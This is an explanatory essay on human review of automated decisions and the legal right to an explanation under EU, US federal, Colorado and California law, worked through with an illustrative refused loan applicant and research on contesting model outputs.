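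The survey's groups of studies don't quite add up to its totals, so the pattern matters more than the exact count. Experience probably reduces automation bias but doesn't reliably remove it, since the radiologists reading mammograms were doing something close to their normal job and still followed many wrong suggestions.

Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people depend more on AI when a task has more variables and when a case is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. They think tired reviewers may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Even a well-qualified loan officer could have these problems near the end of a long queue.

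In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) watched psychologists and computer scientists deal with such a queue. The experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline grades or looked for mistakes they knew the AI tended to make. The study was about how people experience the work, so it doesn't show that these strategies catch more errors, but the break-even formula gives a reason to expect that they do.

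A borderline case reaches a human reviewer only if the system detects it. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when, for example, someone's income records conflict with the income she declared. It warns against assuming that this will happen by itself, because a system can proceed without alerting anyone when it is uncertain, or when it is wrong without being uncertain.

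### Review in offices and courts

Outside the laboratory, a classifier's error rate is usually unknown, so researchers rely on indirect signs such as how often staff override the system and how long they take. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A computer calculated the profile from a person's answers to 24 questions, and job centre staff could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that staff changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. Staff had little time, and some worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors.

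If 5% of profiles were wrong, staff could have corrected at most 12% of the errors, because they changed only 0.58% of profiles. Nobody measured the true error rate, but it seems unlikely that 24 questions could describe a person's whole situation well enough for the profiles to be nearly always right. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

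A Kentucky law from 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding on bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of defendants they released, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that, among defendants with similar, moderate scores, judges overrode the recommendation of release without money bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

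*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of such scores in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk score and a recommendation for a random selection of arrested people. This had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A later analysis of the trial, led by Eli Ben-Michael, found that the scores did not make the decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. This is some of the best field evidence for keeping a person in charge, although it comes from one county.

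Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly disregarded a new sentencing risk assessment tool, which several called useless. Pruss attributes this less to distrust of algorithms than to local habits, changes that had weakened the tool, and poor communication with judges.

Reviewers may also override a classifier because they have a goal other than accurate prediction. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, where judges often showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk scores. The scores correctly reflected that young people reoffend more often, but the judges considered them less blameworthy. That is a reason to disagree with the recommendation, not the prediction. Counting such overrides as mistakes would understate how well the judges predict reoffending.

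Judges can depart from a score without much risk to themselves, unlike job centre staff, who have to answer to a supervisor. This may explain much of the difference between Kentucky and Poland. It also suggests that automation bias is only part of why reviewers accept wrong outputs. Some may see the error and decide that objecting isn't worth the trouble.

A lack of time can limit reviewers just as much. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a US health insurer, that compared treatments with a list of approved diagnoses and flagged mismatches for denial. Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through it in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to open and read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the reporting and said that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and takes place after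 patients have received treatment.

Patients who sued another insurer, UnitedHealth, in 2023 allege, but have not yet proved, that it used an algorithm to cut short their nursing home stays, overriding their doctors. The news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and does not determine what the company will pay for. If STAT's report is right, staff could technically disagree with the algorithm, but the target left them almost no room to do so.

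The ICO found that hiring managers may barely look at low-scoring candidates before rejecting them. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they fully automated rejections. For a rejected candidate, such a cursory review may differ little from an automated rejection.

### When reviewers cannot correct what they see

Two benefit scandals show that the value of human review depends heavily on what reviewers have the power to do. Australia's Robodebt program replaced most of the checking that officials used to do. Compliance officers had previously investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records, and could ask an employer for payslips. From 2016, recipients had to explain the mismatches themselves. If they could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the system averaged their yearly income and calculated a debt. The number of cases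 rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Some officials saw the problem, including Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who warned the head of her department in 2017 that people were receiving false debts. But an officer who handled individual cases could not change the averaging rule that produced the debts. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

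In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a risk model from 2013 to score applications, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could search the file for problems, but they could not tell whether the score rested on evidence or on something irrelevant. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later found the administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

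When staff did find a problem, a strict reading of the law kept them from setting a proportionate penalty. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Courts upheld this reading until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the result an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. An explanation of the score might have helped staff see that they were investigating the wrong families, but it would not have let them reduce the penalty.

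### Whether the law should rely on reviewers

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that evidence like this undermines such policies. Green examined 41 of them and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an ability most people have not shown. Green thinks the policies also do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of its classifier by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

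Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), who support human oversight, share this concern. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also want some people to check individual outputs and others, who can have the system retrained or redesigned, to look for patterns across many cases. Only the second group could have fixed the problem in the Robodebt case.

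Green would make agencies justify their use of an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would have to provide evidence, from experiments with its own staff, that people can perform the oversight it proposes, and the public could review and reject the plan. Agencies could no longer assume that human oversight works until there is a scandal.

The main reply to Green is that review has worked in some places. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child welfare hotline see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and the staff did not know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that these staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

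Because the fault was accidental, it was close to an experiment that planted errors among real decisions. The staff were better placed than the reviewers in most of the other examples because they had heard or read the original report, could look up the family's history, and had done the same job before the score existed. In a later study of the same hotline, Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions.

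A Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women also had encouraging results. Radiologists who worked with AI found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, with 44% less reading and almost no increase in false alarms. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each image, so that radiologists could give the most suspicious images more attention. The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, which is an easier test than whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. HMRC's pilot worked better than its later rollout because experienced staff consulted other records before stopping anyone's payments.

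These successes are consistent with Green's proposal, which would allow review that has evidence behind it, and they suggest that an agency could often produce such evidence. Airports already test their screeners with software that inserts images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage and records how many the screeners notice. A lender could similarly add refusals with deliberately falsified records to its officers' queue, along with refusals it has carefully verified. The share of refusals with falsified records that the officers overturn would give h, the share of verified refusals they overturn would give f, and a full investigation of a random sample of real refusals would give e.

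## What explanation the law gives to the person affected

The loan applicant could spot an error that an officer would probably miss, but only if she knew that three missed payments had counted against her. What she can find out depends largely on where she lives. In the EU, she can ask for an explanation of an automated refusal. In the United States, a lender must give her reasons for refusing credit, whether or not it used a computer.

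### The dispute over the GDPR

After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, some researchers wrote that it had created a "right to explanation" for automated decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it had not. The words "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appear only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but is not legally binding. Lawmakers considered including explanation among the safeguards that Article 22 requires, but left it out.

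The GDPR does require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. This phrase appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must tell people when they collect data, and in Article 15, which covers what people can ask for later. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that a company can't explain a decision it has not yet made, so the phrase in Articles 13 and 14 must refer to how the system works in general. They thought it should mean the same in Article 15. On this reading, the invented lender could tell its applicant that it considers income, credit history and time in a job without saying why it refused her.

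Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed later that year. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision, and that a general description of the system rarely does. They also thought that explaining a system and explaining a decision were less distinct than they seemed. Someone who has the lender's formula and the applicant's data can calculate the 52.5%.

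### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, claiming that its method was a trade secret.

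The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK had to sue again.

The second court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

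In February 2025 the EU court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people can't fully use their right to contest automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. The court read recital 71 as supporting this view, although a recital could not have created the right by itself.

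The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied* to the person's data, however complex the system is, and the person must be able to understand which of her data it used. If CK's real assessment differed from the one the company had shown her, the company also had to explain the difference.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a company cannot satisfy Article 15 just by giving a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even the lender's short formula would be a poor answer without the applicant's data or any indication of what z means.

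The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in the same year that Wachter and Mittelstadt denied that the GDPR contained a right to explanation. However, the Court did not say which changes a company should describe. A lender that mentioned only a higher income could argue that it had followed the suggestion, even though this would draw the applicant's attention away from the error.

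A separate part of Article 15 partly makes up for this weakness by entitling people to a copy of their personal data. The Court treated access to this copy as the proper way to check whether the data are correct.

### When the explanation contains a trade secret

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

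This takes the decision away from the company, which has an interest in calling things secret. It may also allow a check that the person affected could not do alone, since an authority that has the formula can run it on CK's data and see whether the company told her the truth. But the authority needs time and expertise to do this, and it may still conclude that most of the material should stay secret.

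The procedure can also be slow. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court. CK's case over a 10-euro contract went back to Vienna more than five years after her first victory.

The ruling applies only to automated decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR. If a loan officer had properly considered the application, the applicant could still request her data, but her right to an explanation would be much less certain.

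### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of that gap, because it also covers decisions made by people who relied on an AI system. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can request an explanation if all of the following are true:

- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than one used for critical infrastructure.
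- The decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on them.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III covers areas such as credit scoring, recruitment, education, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. It leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, so someone whose bank froze her account over a suspicious payment would probably have to rely on the GDPR.

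The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act doesn't define these words further. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), an Austrian consumer guide from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, interprets them broadly. Under this interpretation, the deployer should give the main reasons, the data about the person, how much each criterion mattered, and roughly how the system works. The deployer should also say whether a person could have corrected the output and whether anyone did. This could reveal, for example, that an officer had confirmed 200 refusals in a day without changing any.

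The guide was written for the Austrian social ministry and doesn't bind courts. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, takes a similar view in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that the standard from the Dun & Bradstreet case should also apply to Article 86, since both concern a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful". BEUC also wants the Commission to publish guidelines and deployers to explain decisions without being asked, warning that the right could otherwise become a formality.

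If a credit agency calculates the score and a phone company acts on it, the applicant may not know whom to ask. The companion guide for businesses, also called *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), says she could probably direct her request to the agency, which uses the AI system. She could identify the agency by asking the phone company for her data under the GDPR.

Both guides warn that AI systems are hard to distinguish from simple algorithms. This could matter to the loan applicant, because the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that some uses of logistic regression are too basic to count as AI. A lender with a three-input formula might therefore argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to it.

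### Whether Article 86 applies in December 2026

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the tests for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of the companies that build and use them. For Annex III systems, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable.

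In practice, people probably can't use the right yet. The amendment also rewrote Article 111, which exempts older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the Chapter III date, the Act now applies to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. For credit models that date is December 2027, so on this wording the deployer of a model already in use in December 2026 doesn't have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

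A lender would have the stronger case that Article 86 does not require it to explain a refusal, because Article 111 exempts these operators from the whole Act except its bans on certain practices. An applicant could argue that the exemption should not cover explanations. The amendment's preamble describes the exemption mainly as a way to spare companies from redesigning or recertifying products they already sell, and a lender can explain a refusal without doing either. Until a court decides otherwise, someone refused in December 2026 would be unwise to depend on Article 86.

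Borrowers can rely instead on the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros and which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and for a person to review it, even if the decision was not *solely* automated. A lender that rejects an application after consulting a credit database must also tell the applicant, without being asked, the result, which database it used and what categories of data it considered. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the delay affects rejected job applicants more than rejected borrowers.

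### The American statement of reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. The details are in a federal rule called Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days.

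The lender must give the principal reasons it actually relied on. Under Regulation B, it cannot tell an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the American statement contains much less information than the explanation the EU court described.

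The commentary accepts two ways of choosing which reasons to give when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The first comparison gives the same figures as the SHAP table for the lender's formula, where all three factors count against this applicant, so a lender using that comparison might list all three.

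Suppose the applicants who only just pass average 50,000 euros in income, five years in the job and half a missed payment, which gives a z of 0.85. Compared with them, this applicant loses 0.75 for missed payments and nothing for the other two factors. The second method would therefore give missed payments as the only reason, which would lead her to find the error, but both letters would be lawful.

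Complex models make it harder to identify the reasons for a decision. In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. Lenders could use post-hoc explanations, but they had to be able to validate them, which the CFPB noted might be impossible for some opaque models. This condition was demanding because popular attribution methods often disagree with each other.

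Under a second circular, issued in September 2023, lenders could not tick the closest reason on Regulation B's sample form if it did not reflect the real one. For instance, the form offers "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but the invented lender's formula ignores the amount requested. Ticking that box would suggest the applicant could have succeeded by asking for a smaller loan.

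The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons, because the withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. But there is no longer official guidance that this duty can rule out an opaque model, and a lender could now argue that an approximate explanation is enough. Applicants can sue over a missing or inadequate statement of reasons, so courts may have to decide whether an approximate explanation is enough without the circulars to guide them.

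A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is more useful for finding errors in records. If a lender refuses someone partly because of a credit report, it must name the bureau that supplied the report. The person then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute anything inaccurate. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate.

### Colorado and California

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI decisions, but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The replacement is due to apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

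Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result, so a company can't avoid the law by having someone approve each decision. It excludes content moderation and fraud prevention.

Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role to them in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can then ask for their data, have factual errors corrected, and get "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. They can't demand that the deployer correct a score or a prediction.

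The new law does not require deployers to state the principal reasons for a decision, as the 2024 law would have. It mentions "the principal factors used to generate the output" only as something the human reviewer must have enough information to understand. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on what the notices must contain, and these could require more detail. Deployers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. Unlike in the EU, they don't have to show the secret to an authority first.

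Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 deployers will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing legal action. For the first year, the legislature budgeted $46,190 and assumed the work would take two fifths of one full-time job. With so few resources, the state is unlikely to look into many individual complaints.

California's rules, which the state's privacy agency finalised in September 2025, require a fuller explanation. From 1 January 2027, people can ask a business how an automated system processed their personal information to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. The rules apply only to systems that replace human decision-making entirely or almost entirely. A business can avoid them by giving the decision to someone who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the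 result.

The California rules would help a rejected job applicant more than a rejected borrower, because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy law. That data includes most of the information in an application for a personal loan.

### Two letters to the applicant

A European lender that answered the applicant's request fully, and took its duties under the GDPR and the credit directive seriously, might write:

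> We refused your loan application by automated means. We estimated a 52.5% chance that you would repay, and we approve loans at 70% or more. We used your yearly income (50,000 euros), your time in your present job (five years) and your credit record, which lists three missed payments. We obtained the record from [name of the credit agency]. The missed payments lowered our estimate the most. If the record had shown none, our estimate would have been 73% and we would have approved the loan. We would also have approved it if your income had been about 65,000 euros. If any of this information is wrong, you can have it corrected. You can also give us your view, ask for a member of staff to review the decision, and contest it. You have the right to complain to the data protection authority.

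An American lender might write:

> We cannot approve your loan application. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
> - level of income
> - length of employment
>
> We relied partly on a report from [name, address and telephone number of the credit bureau]. The bureau did not make this decision and cannot tell you why we made it. You can get a free copy of the report from the bureau within 60 days, and you can dispute any inaccurate or incomplete information in it.
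>
> [Standard notice about credit discrimination, with the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender.]

From January, a lender in Colorado could add:

> We used an automated system to estimate whether you would repay, and we refused your application because of its estimate. You can ask us for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. You can also request your data, have factual errors corrected, and ask for a person to reconsider our decision.

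She can see the mistake as soon as she reads the European letter. She also learns that it decided the outcome, which she could not have known from the American letter. But a less helpful European lender could mention only the counterfactual about income and describe the credit record as "negative entries". She would then have to request her data separately.

The person receives the American letter without having to request it. If she has never missed a payment, its first reason should surprise her, but she would still have to order her credit report to see the three entries and whose debts they were. If she had missed one payment and the bureau had added two more by mistake, the letter would look correct and she might not order the report.

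| | EU | US federal law | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | On request | In the letter, or on request | Not required by the state law |
| The three missed payments | On request, from the lender | On request, from the bureau | On request, from the lender |
| What would have changed the decision | Probably, on request | Not required | Not required |
| Review by a person | On request | Not required | On request, if commercially reasonable |

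If the American bureau deletes the entries, federal law does not oblige the lender to reopen the application. She would have to apply again.

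## Whether an explanation gives grounds to overturn a decision

The loan applicant can learn why the lender refused her by reading a letter that lists the three missed payments. To get the refusal reversed, she also has to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation methods cannot establish that a decision was wrong, and that people need other kinds of evidence.

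Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the deployer's own standards. Most disputes never reach a court, so people have to negotiate with the deployer, and a lender will find it hard to defend a refusal that breaks its own rules. An applicant could also challenge the rules themselves, for instance by arguing that a threshold of 0.7 is too strict, but Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections of this kind.

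### Wrong about her or wrong about someone similar

They distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong | Example for a refused borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the true state of affairs | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true data warrant | Given her true data, her chance of repaying is above the threshold |
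| "Somewhere" contestability | The decision would be wrong for some similar person | The lender would approve a slightly richer applicant whom it should refuse |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The estimated probability is off for some similar person | The estimate for that applicant is 50% and should be 55%, but the decision is the same |

A person who proves an error at either of the top two levels has shown that the deployer got that person's case wrong, whereas an error at a lower level might affect only other people.

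Explanations seem useful for finding errors because people can compare them with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on data about 1,000 German borrowers and looked for refusals with odd explanations. One refused applicant had asked for 1,344 marks, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. A difference of 38 marks should hardly matter, and asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower. The tree was also a poor model, classifying 68% of test cases correctly when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. Even so, this applicant may still have been a bad risk.

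A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows why. Suppose a lender has one input, x, which runs from 0 to 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5, but its faulty model estimates the chance as 2x when x is below 0.5.

| | x | True chance | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
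| Applicant | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The lender tells the applicant that it would have approved her if her x had been 0.26. She rightly objects that she and an applicant with that x are so similar that they should get the same decision. But the lender should reject them both, so approving her would be another mistake.

LIME gives even weaker grounds. If it shows that a higher income lowers the score, contrary to common sense, then the model's estimates are wrong for some cases near the applicant's, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. An anchor can conflict with a rule such as "anyone with this much in savings should get a loan". The model is then wrong about people who meet both, but the applicant may not be one of them. If she does meet such a rule, and the rule is sound, she can argue from it without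 the anchor.

All of this assumes common sense is correct, which it often isn't. For example, a very high income can come from volatile self-employment, so it may be reasonable for a model to lower the score.

These results concern what an explanation can prove. An error near a case may still be a good reason to review it, and Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such an error can be a starting point, but consider it a very weak signal because most models are wrong somewhere.

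### When equally good models disagree

One kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider sufficient comes from model multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about a case. Anyone who trains a model makes choices that have nothing to do with the applicants, such as which random numbers to start from, and different choices would have produced another model that is just as good. Freiesleben and colleagues want deployers to train a random sample of these alternatives and tell people how much the models disagree about their cases.

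Suppose 38 of 100 equally good models would approve an applicant and 62 would refuse her, and that the lender picked one of the 100 at random. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

P(wrong decision about her) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}

The proof is short. Given her true data and the lender's threshold, the right decision is either to approve or to refuse.

| If the right decision is to | Models that are wrong | How often the lender's procedure errs |
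|---|---|---|
| Approve | The 62 that refuse | 62% |
| Refuse | The 38 that approve | 38% |

In both cases the procedure makes the wrong decision about her at least 38% of the time. In practice the 100 models would be a sample from a much larger set, so the 38% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The 38% figure describes the procedure for choosing a model and does not show that refusing her was wrong. If refusing her is the right decision, the 38 models that approve her are wrong, and the lender happened to pick one of the others. The lender could also have approved an applicant whom only 38% of the models approve.

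The count can work against her. Suppose the lender's procedure is right about her more often than not. If refusing her were wrong, the procedure would err 62% of the time, so the refusal must be right. If 62 models had approved her and the lender had picked one of the 38 that refuse, the same reasoning would show that the refusal was wrong. The assumption is hard to check for one person, since a procedure that is reliable on average can be wrong about unusual people most of the time. Still, multiplicity gives much better grounds to someone whose refusal is the minority result. For other refused applicants, it shows that the outcome depended partly on chance, which is a reason for a closer look but not for approval.

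Agreement among the models also proves little. The theorem assumes that the data are correct, but all 100 models might refuse the loan applicant because they would all use the same false record of three missed payments.

Training these models would also be expensive, since each has to meet the same legal and fairness standards as the one in use. The deployer must choose the models without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise it could keep training more until it had a set whose outputs matched its decision.

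### Wrong data and overlooked facts

The loan applicant has much stronger grounds to overturn the refusal if the input values were wrong. If she can prove the correct values, and the lender's model gives a different result with them, then the refusal was wrong by the lender's own standards. This argument depends on the model being right, but a lender can hardly dispute that while relying on the model to refuse people.

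To find out whether an error matters, she needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access. This means that she can run the model a limited number of times on data she chooses herself. With her income and years in the job unchanged, she would get these results:

| Missed payments entered | z | Chance of repayment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (recorded) | 0.1 | 52.5% | Refuse |
| 2 | 0.4 | 59.9% | Refuse |
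| 1 | 0.7 | 66.8% | Refuse |
| 0 (true) | 1.0 | 73.1% | Approve |

The lender would reverse its decision if it used her true record. She also learns that she has to get all three entries removed, because the lender would still refuse her if the credit bureau deleted only two. The query doesn't show whose debts they are, so to complete her argument she would also need evidence such as a letter from the creditor.

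The data can also be correct but leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call this missing information overruling evidence. A student flagged for cheating by a detection program could show her drafts, and a borrower refused a loan could point to savings that the formula leaves out. The researchers support considering such evidence with a theorem that decisions based on more information are, on average, wrong no more often than those based on less, provided the estimated probabilities are correct.

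For the number of errors, this holds in general only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose each applicant in a group has a 75% chance of repaying. A lender with a threshold of 70% approves them all and is wrong about 25% of them. It then learns a new fact that splits the group into two equal halves, with chances of 90% and 60%. It approves the first half and is wrong about 10% of them, and it refuses the second half and is wrong about 60% of them, so its overall error rate rises to 35%. The lender is still better off, because bad loans fall from 25% to 5% of the group, and a threshold of 70% makes sense only if bad loans are worse than wrong refusals. But for applicants as a group, extra information can mean more wrong refusals.

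In practice, the applicant also has to argue for how much her savings should count, because the lender has no model of how savings affect repayment. The lender will suspect that people only mention facts in their favour.

Freiesleben and colleagues think Europeans arguably already have a right to all this evidence, since the GDPR lets people express their point of view and contest automated decisions. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling did not recognize a right that broad.

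### What counterfactuals can reveal

Huang and Grote examine three kinds of failure and find that counterfactuals help much more with some than with others, and most with discrimination. The explanation "If you had been white, you would have got an interview" may on its own be sufficient grounds to demand that an employer withdraw a rejection.

A person often needs more than the counterfactual to overturn a decision. Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected after a personality test, would have needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He would also have needed to show that his bipolar disorder caused the low score and did not affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this. An applicant without such reports could receive the same counterfactual but have no grounds to overturn the rejection.

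The counterfactual that would reveal discrimination is also easy to miss. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept a white man with the same CV. With one alternative for each characteristic, testing every combination takes three counterfactuals for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to report can leave out the damaging ones, a practice that Huang and Grote, following other philosophers, call "explanation hacking". They argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves an illegitimate factor, even if a smaller change to another factor would also have changed the decision.

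An auditor could run a test like this on every applicant. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a program that replaces protected characteristics and their known proxies with the values of the advantaged group, then scores each person again. On US census data, reviewing 5% of decisions was enough to find 55% of the people whose outcome changes under this test. Because the same test defines who should be found, the result shows that the program saves reviewers time, but not that it finds most discrimination. The program cannot detect the influence of a proxy that nobody has listed.

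Counterfactual explanations are less helpful when a generally accurate model does not fit an individual. For example, a vegan patient with thalassemia might be told that a hospital's model would not have predicted chronic fatigue if he ate meat. This helps him only if he knows that the model's pattern probably reflects a lack of iron and that his illness causes excess iron.

Whether a counterfactual explanation reveals an error in the data depends on luck, as the two possible explanations of the loan refusal showed. Huang and Grote think it would be simpler for a lender to ask applicants to confirm their data.

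Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test several of them. Many people would not know what to test, which Huang and Grote compare to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows her own life but not which part of it is relevant. A doctor knows what to ask, and a case worker of the kind Vredenburgh proposes could do the same for someone contesting a decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much society should pay for this.

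### Secrets and gaming

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sets out how such queries could work. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their data. The organisation would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. In Stewart's example, a hiring program gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The higher score would not automatically reverse the rejection, but she could appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

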